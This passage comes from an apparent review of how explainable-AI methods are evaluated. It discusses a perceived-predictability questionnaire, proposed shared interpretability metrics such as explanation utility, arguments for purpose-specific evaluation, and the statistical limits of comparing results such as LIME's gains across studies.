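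A standard questionnaire would solve this problem. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed one in *Perceived System Predictability* to measure how predictable a system seems to its users. People rate six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", from 1 to 7. In a first experiment, 200 people judged a fictional program that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Their ratings differed clearly between versions designed to be more or less predictable.

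In a second experiment, another 200 people studied 20 outputs of a program that labels sentences as positive or negative, then predicted its output for new sentences. Participants rated heatmaps higher for predictability than bar charts of the same values, but predicted no more accurately with them. Random noise in the program made predictions less accurate but didn't change the ratings. The correlation between ratings and accuracy was only 0.05, but after Schuff and colleagues adjusted for trust and other factors, higher ratings went with somewhat more accurate predictions.

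The questionnaire is a clear improvement on questions that researchers make up for a single study, but it measures a feeling. The same score can also mean different things in different studies, because ratings reflected the program's unpredictability in the task with shapes but not in the task with sentences. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own sense of whether a sentence was positive and mistook it for knowledge of the program. If so, the scores would be least informative on familiar tasks, which many explanation studies use.

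### A shared measure of performance

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, from November 2026, proposes a broader standard for research on the inner workings of models. Its authors complain that researchers use incompatible metrics, pick favourable examples and leave out obvious baselines. They recommend reporting five things about every method:

- attribution faithfulness: whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the measured effect of changing that component
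- completeness: how much of the model's behaviour the identified components account for
- stability: whether the findings stay the same with a different random seed or a reworded input
- causal validity: whether the behaviour needs these components, and whether they are enough to produce it
- human interpretability: whether people can understand and use the explanation

For the last of these, people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, look for the causes of errors and propose fixes. The main measure is explanation utility, which is how much an explanation improves the accuracy of people's predictions. Another measure is how far people agree on what an explanation means. This is useful, but people can agree on a wrong interpretation. They probably would if a feature labelled "plants" also responded to factories.

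Explanation utility removes two of the seven sources of difference because it fixes the outcome and the baseline, but studies can still choose different items. In the worked example, explanation utility equals the raw gain, which is 0.32 for the feature visualizations and 0.04 for the explanations of film reviews. Choosing less extreme photographs could reduce the 0.32 to 0.07.

A baseline of no explanation can also be too easy to beat. Against that baseline, a utility of 0.32 for feature visualizations looks excellent, but natural exemplars reached about 0.42 in the same experiment. The survey tells researchers to compare methods with simpler alternatives, but the formula doesn't include them. The authors present their framework as a starting point and accept that its results will depend on the task and that human studies are expensive.

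### The case against one standard

People need different things from explanations, even when their jobs look similar. Kim and colleagues describe interviews about two AI systems in finance, one that scores credit applications and one that scores insurance claims or other cases for possible fraud. Both systems list the features that contributed most to a score, and their users are domain experts without technical training. The list seemed to suit credit approval, where staff check whether individual conditions are met. The fraud investigators found it insufficient because they needed to combine the features into a plausible story of how someone had committed the fraud. Combining both groups' results into one score for feature lists in finance would hide this difference.

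Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* that an explanation's purpose should determine how it is tested. An engineer debugging a model may need an explanation that describes it very accurately, while someone making a quick decision may accept a less accurate one if it is shorter. They object to asking which explanation is "better" without saying for what purpose, as Jeyakumar's study did, and to using forward simulation for every purpose. Someone deciding when to overrule a model needs to know when it is uncertain, so a more suitable test would measure whether people can recognise uncertain predictions from the explanation.

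This is good advice for designing a study, but it produces several standards, so results would be comparable only between studies with the same purpose. Liao and colleagues also surveyed experts and crowd workers to choose the important criteria for each purpose. Such surveys show what people want from an explanation, which may not be what helps them.

A second objection is that researchers may optimise a shared measure without helping anyone. Hase and Bansal point out that three earlier studies used the same cases for the test as for the explanations, so a sentence stating the model's output would have been the perfect explanation. A developer could also raise a system's score for perceived predictability by replacing bar charts with heatmaps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that current practice already rewards explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful.

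These are strong arguments against ranking methods by one number, but if every study invents its own measures, researchers can easily report only the flattering ones. A shared way of describing studies would avoid both problems. Sperrle and colleagues proposed one in 2020, with five groups of properties: the user, the explanation, the model, the task and its environment, and the study design. For prediction tests, the description would ideally also include how the researchers chose the items, how often the model was right on them, and what the best simple strategy would score. If researchers also published every answer, as Zimmermann and colleagues did with IMI, others could recalculate the results for easier or harder items.

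### Comparisons within one study

Comparisons hold only when one study varied the explanation and kept everything else the same. Borowski's participants did better with natural exemplars than with feature visualizations on the same units and the same kind of test. The items were extreme in both conditions, so their ease can't explain the exemplars' advantage, although harder items might change its size. Alufaisan's experiment likewise makes it possible to separate the effect of an anchor from that of the prediction, and the blind ratings of vision transformers make it possible to compare SAE features with neurons.

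Even results from the same study can be too imprecise to compare. In Hase and Bansal's carefully designed study, LIME's gain was 11 points on tabular income data and one point on film reviews, with the same protocol. The difference of about 10 points has a 95% interval from roughly −3 to +23, if the two estimates are independent, so the study leaves open whether LIME's usefulness depends on the type of data.

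In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), domain experts did real tasks from their work using an AI's predictions, with or without heatmaps. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate with heatmaps was one-fifth of the rate without them. Both groups had the predictions, so the difference is evidence about the heatmaps themselves. A comparison with unaided experts could not have isolated the heatmaps' effect. The result still can't be compared with LIME's 11 points, because a five-fold reduction could mean a fall from 5% to 1% or from 50% to 10%.
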